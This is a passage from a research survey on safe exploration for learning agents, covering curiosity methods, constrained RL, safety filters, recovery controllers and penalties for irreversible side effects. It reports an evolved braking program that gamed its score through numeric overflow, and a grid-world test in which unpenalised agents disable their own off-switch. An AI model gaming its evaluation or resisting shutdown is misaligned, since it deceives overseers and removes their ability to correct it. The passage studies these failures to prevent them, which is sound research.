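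Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, measured the cost in a small grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice. An agent that sought information gain discovered the most states, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. They compared it with an agent that sought *empowerment*, meaning control over what happens next:

E(s) = max I(S′; A | s)

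The quantity I measures how much the choice of action A reveals about the next state S′. Empowerment is the value of I when the agent uses the mix of actions that makes I largest. If three actions reliably lead to three different states, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If the agent slides at random whatever it does, empowerment is zero.

The agent that sought only control never died, but it stayed where it started. When the team added the two rewards together, the agent explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than with either reward alone. The advantage was smaller for an agent that had to learn its own description of the states from images.

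A preference for control lets the agent behave differently from people, but steers it away from anything it can't yet control, which may rule out useful skills. A car that avoided every slippery state might never learn to drift into a parking space, a skill the radio-controlled car learned with SOMBRL. Even with this preference, the agent in the grid had to die several times to learn what it couldn't control.

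### Collecting different behaviours

The methods so far reward one agent for reaching new states. *Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2008, instead breeds many policies and keeps those that behave differently from earlier ones. In a common version, as Burda and colleagues describe it, a behaviour's novelty is its distance from the nearest behaviour already seen:

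novelty(b) = min ‖b − bᵢ‖

Here b is a short description of what the policy did, such as where a robot ended up in a maze, and the bᵢ are the descriptions of earlier policies. If a dead end lies right next to the exit, a search that rewards closeness to the exit can get stuck there. Novelty search soon gives low scores to policies that end there, because so many earlier policies did the same.

Novelty alone also rewards useless behaviour. *Quality-diversity search* collects many different behaviours but keeps only the best of each type. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). The designers divide the possible behaviours into cells. For a six-legged robot, a cell might describe the share of time that each foot touches the ground. With five levels per foot, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The algorithm then repeats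 three steps:

1. It picks a stored policy at random and changes it slightly.
2. It runs the new policy and measures both its score and its type of behaviour.
3. It stores the policy if the matching cell is empty or holds a policy with a lower score.

A slow, strange gait can stay in the grid as long as it is the best of its type, and it may later lead to a good one. The algorithm doesn't favour human habits within the grid, but people choose what the grid measures, so it can't preserve differences they didn't think to describe.

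Neither method needs saved states, but both need a reset before each attempt, and many attempts end in a fall. A robot that tried one gait a minute would need almost eleven days to make one attempt per cell. It is more practical to fill the grid in a simulator and let the robot choose from the results, as later hardware experiments do.

### Discoveries and bugs

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected stories from researchers whose programs had found something nobody expected. In one, a MAP-Elites search looked for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk with different amounts of foot contact with the ground. The team assumed that it couldn't walk without any foot contact, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

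Another search looked for ways a robot arm could move a box. The researchers had disabled the gripper so that it couldn't open or close, but the search found a way to hit the box that forced the gripper open and left the fingers holding the box.

In a third case, an evolved program controlled the braking of aircraft landing on a carrier. It received perfect scores by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as close to zero. On a real carrier, a force like that could destroy the aircraft and kill the pilot.

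All three programs scored well, so the score doesn't separate discoveries from bugs. A behaviour is a discovery if it depends on something that also exists outside the computer. Walking on elbows depends on gravity, friction and the shape of the legs, so it was a real discovery, even if the simulated friction was slightly wrong. The braking program depended on a limit of computer arithmetic, so it exploited a bug. The gripper trick is harder to classify without a test on a real arm, because whether it would work there depends on how accurately the simulator models an impact.

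A robot exploring in the real world can't exploit errors in simulated physics. But it can still exploit a faulty sensor or a badly measured reward, and a simulator lets people watch a strange behaviour before it can hurt anyone.

### Returning before exploring

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, argue that curious agents often forget how to reach promising places, and that their random actions often knock them off course on the way back. Their method, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the states it has visited, grouped into cells, with the best route to each cell. It picks a cell, returns to it without exploring, and then tries random actions, up to 100 at a time in the Atari games. It adds any new cells to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.

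The 50-position chain described earlier shows why this helps. Suppose the agent always continues from the furthest position it has saved. A random action moves it forward half the time, so it needs about two tries per position, or 100 in total, compared with about 10¹⁵ full attempts for an agent that always acts at random. If it can't restore saved states and must walk back after each mistake, it needs about 1,200 more steps. That is still very few, but the estimate assumes the agent can walk back after every mistake.

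The table compares scores in *Montezuma's Revenge*, taken from the papers on random network distillation and Go-Explore. The amounts of training differ.

| Method | Average score | Restores saved states | Designers choose what the cells describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration bonus | 2,497 | No | No cells |
| Bonus for errors in predicting an action's result | 400 | No | No cells |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | No | No cells |
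| Go-Explore with cells made from shrunken images | 43,791 | Yes | No |
| Go-Explore that walks back | 97,728 | No | Yes |
| Go-Explore with saved states and designed cells | 1,731,645 | Yes | Yes |
| Average person | 4,753 | | |

The highest score beats the human world record of 1.2 million, but reaching it required both saved states and designers who told the agent to track rooms, positions, levels and keys. The version that walks back to earlier states instead of loading them still did far better than random network distillation, so the method doesn't work only because of saved states. However, that version also had the designers' help, which makes the comparison less fair.

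Go-Explore also solved a simulated robot task in which an arm had to put an object on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. The only reward came when the object reached the right shelf. A standard learning method got no reward in a billion frames. A curiosity method with the same cells and 50 times as much experience as Go-Explore got none either, because it never learned to grasp reliably. Go-Explore found successful sequences for all four shelves. A second phase of training used these sequences in place of human demonstrations and produced policies that worked in 99% of trials.

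Some of these sequences placed the object gently, while others threw it onto the shelf. Throwing may be fine for a simulated object, but not for a real glass. The first paper on the method, *Go-Explore* (2019), predicted that the method would speed up progress in robotics. A physical robot can keep the archive and walk back to a promising place, but it can't restore a broken glass. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested that future versions could learn to explore safely by studying many kinds of simulated catastrophe, but did not test this.

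### A hint about where to look

Recent work on simulated robots tries to make curiosity more useful by telling it where to look. A gripper just above a cup and one pressing against it are in almost the same position, but only the second can learn anything about grasping. TACEX, the method that Iten and colleagues published in September 2026, gives each sense its own weight in the disagreement bonus:

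λ · (ωᵥ‖σᵥ‖ + ωₜ‖σₜ‖ + ω_z‖σ_z‖)

The three terms measure disagreement about what the robot will see, what it will feel, and a compressed summary of its state. A large ωₜ gives the most weight to uncertainty about touch.

In a simulator with one object and no task reward, grippers with a touch bonus learned to approach, grasp and lift the object. Grippers without the bonus rarely touched it. Policies trained only on the data the touch-driven grippers had collected, with no further practice, did well at moving the object to a target.

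With curiosity about touch alone, a gripper in a scene with four objects mostly kept to one of them. Adding curiosity about vision raised the effective number of objects it grasped to about two. This number is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the grasps in bits, so a gripper that divided its grasps equally between two objects would score 2. Although adding vision made exploration more varied, touch alone gave slightly better results on the task with a single object.

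The hint is a human prior, but it restricts the robot less than a demonstration would because it doesn't specify how to touch an object or what to do with it. The robot gets as much reward for a strange grasp as for a familiar one if the models disagree equally about both. But the hint can also misdirect exploration. For example, a robot that had to discover that a door opens when someone approaches the door's sensor would get no touch bonus for finding out.

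Iten and colleagues also used the bonus to guide a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy built on a pretrained vision and language model and trained on human demonstrations. They left the model unchanged and trained a small network to choose the random noise from which the model generates actions. On eight simulated tasks, versions that included touch usually gave the best results. When the pretrained model already explored enough, the bonus was sometimes a distraction.

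TACEX doesn't need saved states, so a physical robot could run it. However, the team has not tested it on hardware, and the bonus doesn't limit how hard the gripper presses. In a simulator, a robot can crush an object to find out how it feels and then get a new one. A real robot would need a separate limit on force, which could protect the object without specifying which movements the robot should try.

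### A novelty reward without new successes

Venture, which Yardımcı published in November 2026, adds random network distillation to the reward of a vision-language-action model:

r′ = r + β · max(z, 0)

Here r is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. The novelty score z is how many standard deviations the copying error is above its recent average. The weight β is small enough that novelty in a typical episode adds about a tenth as much reward as a success. With a larger weight, the robot might drop an object just because doing so was new.

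Yardımcı started with a policy that could do some household tasks in simulation and trained it on 90 others. Before this training, the policy had failed all ten attempts at each of 65 of these tasks. During training with the novelty reward, it succeeded in 3 of 1,156 episodes on those 65 tasks, compared with 5 of 1,106 without the reward. These results show no benefit from the reward, but each version was trained only once.

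The novelty score worked quite well. It was higher for an episode of an unsolved task than for one of a solved task 82 to 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So the robot could recognise unfamiliar situations but didn't learn what to do in them. If the robot did reach more unusual states, Yardımcı would switch to rewarding learning progress (how fast the prediction error falls). If it didn't, the reward was probably too weak.

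Yardımcı cites *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), in which a novelty bonus reached 10.5% success on hard simulated tasks, compared with 13.3% for random action noise. Rewarding novelty helped a lot in games where new rooms lead to the goal, but a robot arm has many more ways to do something new that doesn't help.

The Venture experiment could also run without saved states, but the small weight it gives the novelty reward wouldn't protect a physical robot. On a task the robot has never solved, it has no successes to give up for novelty, so even a small novelty reward can decide what it does.

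### Language models that explore

A language model already knows a lot about kitchens and laboratories from human text, so it may act on that knowledge without checking whether it fits the place it is in. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested this in text-based simulations of a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They listed M facts worth discovering in each world, such as places, objects and ways to use them, and measured how many the agent found without a task:

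coverage = (number of listed facts found) / M

Training a small model only to complete tasks reduced its average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. After training on a mixture of tasks and free exploration, with coverage as the reward for exploring, the same model averaged 77.2% task success, compared with 73.9% after training on tasks alone. Success rose to 79.5% when the agent could explore before receiving the task.

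This training uses groups of attempts in the same world, so it needs resets and, in practice, parallel copies. The list of facts is also a strong human prior, because the agent gets no reward for discovering anything that isn't on it. Once trained, though, the agent can explore a new place without a list. To do so safely, it would still need to know which objects it can try without breaking them.

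In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an AI coding assistant on a simulated island with hills, blocks, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Each copy spent thirty hours there and kept notes in text files. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored, so its behavior wasn't entirely undirected.

Much of what the agents did was recognisably human. They drew stars and sailboats with blocks, and one invented versions of basketball and bowling. But six agents also discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it mid-jump, because it keeps the speed of the jump. The designers hadn't known that their simulator allowed this, but it wasn't a bug. Real thrown objects also keep the thrower's speed, which was already known in physics.

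The discovery was useful later. When the team deleted it from one agent's notes, that agent took 19 minutes instead of one to throw a block onto the island's highest point. Notes could also stop an agent from exploring. One agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and had to throw them instead. After the team erased this false claim, the agent built taller towers.

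The simulated island returned to its original state every hour, but the agent kept its notes. In the fifth hour, one agent threw its only ring into the sea to see how far it would go, then built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. The next reset restored the ring. Without resets, the ring would have stayed lost, and the agent could have used its notes to avoid repeating the mistake only if it had found another ring. Cloos and colleagues advise against letting cars or factory robots improvise and recommend giving agents safe playgrounds instead.

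## Tests of penalties, filters and recovery controllers

Safe sets and SOOPER's checked plans come with proofs, but the proofs rely on error margins that nobody can guarantee for a large neural network. Engineers therefore often use simpler limits. They penalize the agent for harm, correct its actions before the motors carry them out, or let a second controller take over when the robot is about to fall. These limits work with large policies, but they usually can't guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

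### Learning a limit by breaking it

A Markov decision process with a safety constraint, C(π) ≤ d, is known as a *constrained Markov decision process*. The most common way to solve it is to turn the limit into a penalty whose size changes during training. The agent maximises

J(π) − λ · (C(π) − d)

where λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of experience, the algorithm adjusts the price:

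λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − d))

The penalty per fall rises only when the agent has exceeded the limit. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, a starting penalty of 0.001 and a step size η of 0.035. Suppose a robot trained with these settings earns one extra point per episode by running so recklessly that it always falls. Each batch raises the penalty by 0.035 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.033, so falling stops being worthwhile after about 30 batches. With ten episodes in a batch, the robot has fallen about 300 times by then. A higher starting penalty would prevent some of these falls, but it could also teach the robot to stand still.

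Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on a cost budget are safe only after training has converged, and even then only with high probability.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to keep every policy close to the limit, including the early ones. Their algorithm, CPO, uses recent data to predict how a change to the policy would affect reward and cost. It picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If δ is the largest change allowed, the true cost of the new policy is at most

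d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest expected change in cost, in any state, when the new policy chooses one action instead of the old policy. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.02, the bound is d + 1,980ε. If a fall costs 1 and ends the episode, the total cost can't exceed 1, so the bound is useful only when ε is below about 0.0005. In practice, CPO's cost can be lower than the bound, and CPO kept to its constraints in the paper's own tests on simulated walking robots.

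OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a shared set of simulated tasks for measuring progress. In these tasks, a robot incurs a cost when, for example, it runs into clutter. Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to formulate safe exploration in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and tested CPO and Lagrangian methods alongside ordinary learners. According to Neurohive's *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, these algorithms easily solved the simplest tasks, but the hardest were too difficult for them.

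Daneshmand and colleagues found a similar pattern in July 2026. They trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to the standard learning method PPO, with the same limit of 0.05 falls per episode. Both met the limit on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that moves in a vertical plane. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, CPO ended training at 0.10 falls per episode and PPO-Lagrangian at 0.33. On a simulated Unitree Go1 robot dog, CPO ended at 0.96 and PPO-Lagrangian at 0.38. CPO fell more often on the Go1 than PPO with no safety limit, and earned about a tenth of PPO's reward. The team says poor tuning didn't cause these results, but it ran both methods largely on default settings, so that remains uncertain.

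A penalty also limits only the behavior it measures. When the team penalized time spent away from an upright pose instead of penalizing falls, both methods stayed within the new limit on Ant, but the agent trained with CPO still fell at least 11,119 times during training.

Penalties don't restrict behaviour just because it is unfamiliar, so a strange gait that never causes a fall incurs no penalty. CPO keeps each policy close to the previous one, but many small changes can still produce a policy far from the first one and from anything people do.

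### Correcting an action before it happens

A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. If the policy proposes an unsafe action, the filter finds the closest safe one by solving a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise (u − u_proposed)², provided that u is safe

Suppose a robot is 10 centimetres from a wall and chooses a new velocity every tenth of a second. If it can stop instantly, any velocity up to 1 metre per second is safe, because it covers at most 10 centimetres before the next decision. The filter lowers a proposed velocity of 1.5 to 1.0, but doesn't change 0.8 or −2 (a negative velocity moves the robot away from the wall).

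A real robot needs time to brake. If it slows down by 2 metres per second each second, a robot moving at velocity u travels 0.1u + u²/4 metres before it stops, so the fastest safe velocity is 0.46 metres per second. A filter that checked only the robot's next position would let it reach the wall at 1 metre per second, too late to stop. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes between states that satisfy a limit now and *feasible* states, from which the policy will keep satisfying it. *FAITH* (2026) counts a state as feasible if at least one policy could avoid harm from there indefinitely.

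The filter needs a model of the robot to determine which states are feasible. If a wet floor halves the braking, a robot travelling at 0.46 metres per second needs 15 centimetres to stop and hits the wall. Designers who prepare for the wet floor would lower the speed limit to 0.36 metres per second, which also rules out some speeds that are safe on a dry floor. The filter is not biased toward what people usually do, but it excludes safe behaviour when its model is too cautious or when people set a stricter limit than necessary, such as a ban on all contact with the wall.

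### Moving along the limit

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", changes what the agent's actions mean, so that the agent can choose freely among them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many common robots, including wheeled ones. For each limit, the method adds a *slack variable* that tracks how much room is left. In the wall example, the robot's position plus the remaining room must equal the position of the wall. The combinations that satisfy this equation form a line, or a curved surface when there are more variables, and the agent can move only along it. The method makes it harder to move towards the wall as the slack runs out.

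For one of the slack formulas in the paper, the executed velocity works out as

u · (βs)² / (1 + (βs)²)

where s is the room left and β sets how close the robot can get before it slows down much. With β = 10, the robot moves at 96% of the proposed velocity when it is half a metre from the wall, 50% at 10 centimetres and 1% at 1 centimetre. Liu and colleagues prefer another formula, which leaves actions unchanged when the robot is far from the limit.

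The designers need equations for the robot's motion and for every limit. A moving person is hard to describe with equations, so the team trained a neural network to estimate the distance to a person's body. A real TIAGo++ robot then used a learned policy to carry a cup of water upright past someone who was reaching for an orange. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) adds a proof that disturbances can cause only bounded violations of the limits, and a test in which a real robot learned to play air hockey.

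The original method slows the robot even when it moves away from a limit. A robot 10 centimetres from the wall that tries to back away at 1.5 metres per second moves at only 0.75, although backing away is safe. In July 2026, Magliano and colleagues fixed this by checking, for each limit, whether the proposed action would bring the robot closer to it. Only the limits that the robot would approach change the action, so it can back away at full speed. The safety guarantee is the same as before, but it requires a perfect model and perfectly specified limits.

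In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 runs each, the new version learned faster than the other and usually performed better by the end. Violations stayed close to zero, though they were sometimes higher at the start of training because the robot could move more freely. In the hardest air hockey task, faster strokes caused small violations because the model left out the motors' torque.

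An ordinary learner without the limits couldn't learn that task at all, so excluding some actions can make good ones easier to find. In two other tasks, the ordinary learner's final policy broke the limits. Some of the highest-scoring behaviour in those tasks was dangerous, and a safety method should prevent it.

A related version learns the limit from data when no one can write a formula for it. It normally begins with a period of unrestricted movement. Magliano and colleagues found that removing this period and using a fixed safety margin made learning faster and safer in one simple task.

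### Choosing only from what is possible

A filter can keep the learner from distinguishing between actions. In the braking example, the filter changes proposals of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 to the same value, 0.46. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (Richter, Giammarino and colleagues, July 2026) avoids this by giving the learner only feasible choices.

FAOC uses *model predictive control*, which plans a short movement with a model, carries out the first part and then plans again. The learner chooses a target for each plan, such as where a robot arm should be at the end. If the arm can reach any position between 0.2 and 0.7 metres, FAOC converts the learner's output of −1 to 0.2, 0 to 0.45 and 1 to 0.7. As the arm moves, the range changes and so does the conversion. With several dimensions, FAOC finds a point inside the feasible set and stretches the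 learner's choices outwards from it. The learner can therefore choose any feasible target, however unusual, but never an infeasible one.

This works only if the set has no holes or dents. Obstacles can create them, so in the paper's simulated table tennis task, the planner enforced limits on the arm's own movement, while the learner had to learn to avoid obstacles by itself. Each plan must also end in a state where the robot can stay within its limits indefinitely. In the table tennis task, FAOC learned from less data and performed better than other methods that combine learning with this kind of planning.

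### A controller that steps in

A recovery controller is a backup policy that returns the robot to a stable pose and then gives control back to the learner. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested one at Google on the Unitree A1, a 12.7-kilogram robot dog. The controller took over when the robot's body was lower than 20 centimetres or higher than 30, tilted more than 15 degrees, or moved or rolled sideways too fast. The team based these thresholds on a theory of balance and then adjusted them on the real robot.

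In simulation, the controller kept control until a rough model predicted that the learner would stay out of danger for a short time. The real robot didn't have enough computing power for this, so the controller acted for one second at a time.

*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports that a robot learned in 45 minutes to walk using 34% less energy, and in 29 minutes to walk with its feet 41% closer together. It did not fall while learning either task. It fell four times in 28 minutes of learning to balance on two legs, a task it had first practised in simulation. With most of the other learning methods, the real robot fell too often to collect even ten attempts.

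The team also compared its controller with Recovery RL, an earlier method that uses a neural network to predict danger. Before the first update on the narrow-walking task, the robot did not fall with either method, but Recovery RL took control on 75.6% of steps and Google's controller on only 6.8%. Most of Recovery RL's takeovers in this test therefore prevented safe behaviour.

Tightening the thresholds in simulation had a similar effect. When the team halved the allowed sideways speed and roll rate, average falls on the narrow-walking task dropped from 335 to 275, a small change compared with the variation between runs, but reward dropped by 57%. Looking further ahead before returning control worked much better. With a lookahead of about a third of a second, the robot fell 204 times instead of 551, and reward dropped by only about 6%.

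A recovery controller can also make a new behaviour dangerous, even one that is safe by itself, if it interrupts with a different gait. The simulated robot fell in 9.5% of attempts at pacing, in which the legs on each side move together, compared with 2.5% of attempts at narrow walking. Yang and colleagues attribute the higher rate for pacing partly to the controller's different gait, which made the robot wobble at each takeover.

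### Who gets the credit?

When two controllers share a robot, the learning algorithm needs a rule for which actions to credit to the learner. When the recovery controller on Google's robot did something other than what the learner had proposed, the robot still recorded the proposed action and subtracted 1 from the reward. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that recording actions this way distorts methods such as PPO, which assume that the learner produced all the data.

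The distortion is clearest when the learner gets credit for the recovery controller's actions. Suppose a tilting robot can step left or right, both work equally well, and the learner would step right 10% of the time. When a step turns out well, PPO makes that step more likely. A right step raises the preference for right by 0.9, and a left step lowers it by 0.1. If the learner makes its own choices, these changes cancel out on average, because left steps are nine times as common. But if the recovery controller always steps right, every change raises the preference for right. The learner gradually copies the controller, even though its own habit was just as good.

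The usual correction weights each action by how likely the learner was to choose it compared with the controller. But a controller that always chooses the same action in a given state has no probability density to divide by. SafeExplorer avoids this by ignoring the controller's actions when it updates the policy:

∇J = E[ G · Σ mₜ · ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

The sign ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the policy, and G is the total reward, including reward earned after a takeover. The number mₜ is 1 when the learner acted and 0 when the controller did. Daneshmand and colleagues proved that this update is unbiased for the expected reward of the learner and controller working together.

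SafeExplorer removes accidental imitation of the controller but deliberately adds back a smaller amount, by training the learner to copy the controller's actions from successful recoveries. The full algorithm is therefore biased. On Ant, where the controller often failed, the copying added 2,524 points of reward. The correction alone was not enough, because it leaves the learner with no direct guidance in the states where the controller acts.

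### Counting all the falls

The table shows the average number of falls across ten training runs on each simulated robot. The last column adds the falls while the team trained the recovery controller.

| Robot | PPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | SafeExplorer | SafeExplorer and its controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 17 | 9 | 15 | 183 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 838 | 3,586 | 866 | 18,589 |
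| Go1 | 17,458 | 37,364 | 12,859 | 830 | 6,299 |

Compared with PPO, SafeExplorer reduced falls by factors of about 255, 43 and 21, with similar or higher reward. If all the falls from training the controller are also counted against a single run, the factors shrink to 21, 2 and 2.8. By that count, CPO had far fewer falls than SafeExplorer on Ant, but it earned less than half the reward. These smaller factors are a worst case, because several runs can share one controller and it can be trained in a simulator or a padded rig.

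A poor recovery controller can be worse than none. Daneshmand and colleagues measured how often different controllers could save a simulated two-legged walker that was about to fall. One that succeeded 97% of the time reduced falls from about 38,000 to 9,600, though it also cut reward by a quarter. Controllers that succeeded 72% and 58% of the time led to about 120,000 and 116,000 falls, and the walker hardly learned its task. The team recommends measuring this success rate before training begins.

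The SafeExplorer paper acknowledges that its method relies on "a hand-designed safe region and a recovery controller that can fail", and that its results come only from simulation. The Go1 experiment would take about 44 hours on a real robot, not counting the controller's training.

### What each limit rules out

The tests used different robots and tasks, so the table can't rank the methods.

| Method | Violations during training | Final reward | Needed in advance | Tested on hardware | Safe behaviour it may exclude |
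|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO and PPO-Lagrangian | Many on harder robots | Below SafeExplorer's | A cost and a limit | Not in these tests | Little, if the cost measures real harm |
| ATACOM with directional limits | Close to zero | Similar to a learner without limits, or better | Equations for the robot and its limits | Only earlier versions | Anything that overcautious limits forbid |
| FAOC | None of the planner's limits, if the model is right | Above similar methods | A model and a suitable planning problem | No | Targets that the planner wrongly rejects |
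| Google's recovery controller | Four falls across three tasks | Improved on all three | A rough model, thresholds and a controller | Yes | Unusual poses, and gaits that clash with the controller |
| SafeExplorer | 15 to 866 falls per run, plus the controller's | Similar to PPO or higher | A safe region and a controller | No | Poses outside the region |

Recovery controllers have the strongest evidence from hardware tests in this group, but they can rule out the most unfamiliar behaviour. Google's thresholds would have stopped the robot from flipping onto its back to walk on its elbows, as a simulated robot did in the quality-diversity experiment. The team also let the learner choose only settings such as step frequency and foot position, so it could vary its walk but not invent a completely different way to move.

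SafeExplorer lets us measure part of this exclusion. On the Go1, the team counted a fall when the robot tilted more than 60 degrees, but the recovery controller took over at about 11 degrees, even at the end of training. Between those angles, the learner could not try its own actions, including any that would have been safe. On HalfCheetah, the safe region grew during training until it covered every state short of a fall, so the learner eventually had complete control. It still averaged only 15 falls per run.

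## Experiments on predicting and avoiding irreversible actions

The filters and recovery controllers in the previous section work only against dangers that someone has described in advance, such as a wall or a fall. Nobody could list everything in a kitchen that a robot might break. An agent that recognised irreversible actions in general wouldn't need such a list. Researchers have tried four main ways of building such an agent, and tested nearly all of them in small simulated worlds.

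One example shows how the four differ. A box stands on one of the four middle squares of a room that is four squares wide and four squares long. An agent can push the box but can't pull it. While the box is in the middle, the agent can reach any side of it and push it anywhere. Once the box touches a wall, the agent can only slide it along that wall, and once it reaches a corner, the agent can't move it again.

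The box can be on any of 16 squares and the agent on any of the other 15, which gives 240 possible arrangements. With the box in the middle, the agent can reach all 240. With the box against a wall it can reach 60, and with the box in a corner only 15.

### Counting what the agent can no longer reach

The simplest test is whether the agent can still return to where it started, which Moldovan and Abbeel required of their Mars rover. Let R(x; y) be the agent's highest achievable probability of getting from state x to state y. If the agent started in s₀ and is now in s, the penalty is 1 − R(s; s₀). This penalty is 1 whether the box is against a wall or in a corner, so once the agent has pushed the box to a wall, it has no reason to keep it out of the corner. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out that such a penalty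 is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

Their alternative, *relative reachability*, counts how many states the agent has lost:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, |S| is the number of states, and s′ is a baseline state. If the baseline has the box in the middle, pushing it to the wall puts 180 of the 240 arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. Pushing it into the corner puts 225 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.94. The agent maximises its reward minus β times this penalty, where β sets how much the penalty matters.

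Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid where a box blocked the way to a goal. The shorter route pushed the box into a corner, and a slightly longer one left it where the agent could still move it. Over 20 runs, agents with the simple penalty always took the shorter route, because either push made the exact starting arrangement unreachable. Agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

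These agents learned by trial and error, starting with random actions, so they had to make the mistake in early episodes before they could avoid it. The exact method also compares every pair of states, which comes to 57,600 pairs for the box room and would be far too many for a kitchen. It gives every state equal weight, even though people may not care about most of the 225 lost arrangements. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which would make the penalty more useful but add a human prior.

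### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can make an agent behave strangely. In one test, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry person. With the starting state as the baseline, the person eating the sushi counted as an irreversible change, so the agent took the dish off the belt on its way to the goal.

Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counted as a deviation from this baseline, and the agent kept losing points for it. With some versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

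*Stepwise inaction* avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. In the box room, the penalty is 0.75 for the push to the wall and 45/240, or 0.19, for the later push into the corner, so the method penalizes each loss once. To catch delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also has to predict what would happen after the action and after doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model for these predictions.

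Doing nothing can cause harm, however. If the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash. With that as the baseline, the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to know that to choose it.

### Keeping other goals attainable

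Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure what the agent could still achieve instead of where it could still go. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real one. Let Qᵢ(s,a) be the total reward it could expect from auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The agent maximises

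R(s,a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary functions can be random, because an action such as breaking a machine affects many goals at once.

Suppose each auxiliary function gives every arrangement of the box room a random score between 0 and 1. The agent does best to go to the highest-scoring arrangement it can reach and stay there. If it can reach n arrangements, the highest score averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.996 with the box in the middle, 0.984 with the box against a wall and 0.938 with the box in a corner. If we ignore travel time, the push to the wall lowers the best attainable score by only 0.012, because plenty of good arrangements remain, and the push from there into the corner lowers it by 0.046. AUP therefore penalises the push into the corner almost four times as much as the push to the wall,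 whereas relative reachability penalises the push to the wall more, because it removes more arrangements.

Turner and colleagues used five small grids and usually 30 random auxiliary functions, though five functions were enough in one test. The table shows which agents avoided each side effect.

| Agent | Crate pushed into a corner | Person hit | Off-switch disabled | Rescued vase put back on the belt | Pallet blocked |
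|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Not avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided | Not avoided |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided |
| AUP, penalty for losses only | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
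| AUP, learned without a model | Avoided | Avoided | Not avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Full AUP | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

The off-switch test shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. An agent about to be shut down can achieve far more if it disables the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not count that gain. Only agents that could plan several steps ahead with a perfect model passed the test. The agent without a model failed because it compared only the next step, when the shutdown had not yet happened.

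AUP is meant to make the final policy cautious, but it doesn't protect anything during training. The agents in these tests explored at random for their first 4,000 episodes.

### Learning from the order of events

An agent without a model can look for patterns in recorded experience. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) compares a falling glass with a rubber ball. In any recording, the glass is always whole before it is broken. The ball bounces, so it is on the table sometimes before and sometimes after it is on the floor.

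Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a neural network to put pairs of shuffled observations in the right order. It estimates

ψ(s, s′) = the probability that s′ comes after s, if both occur

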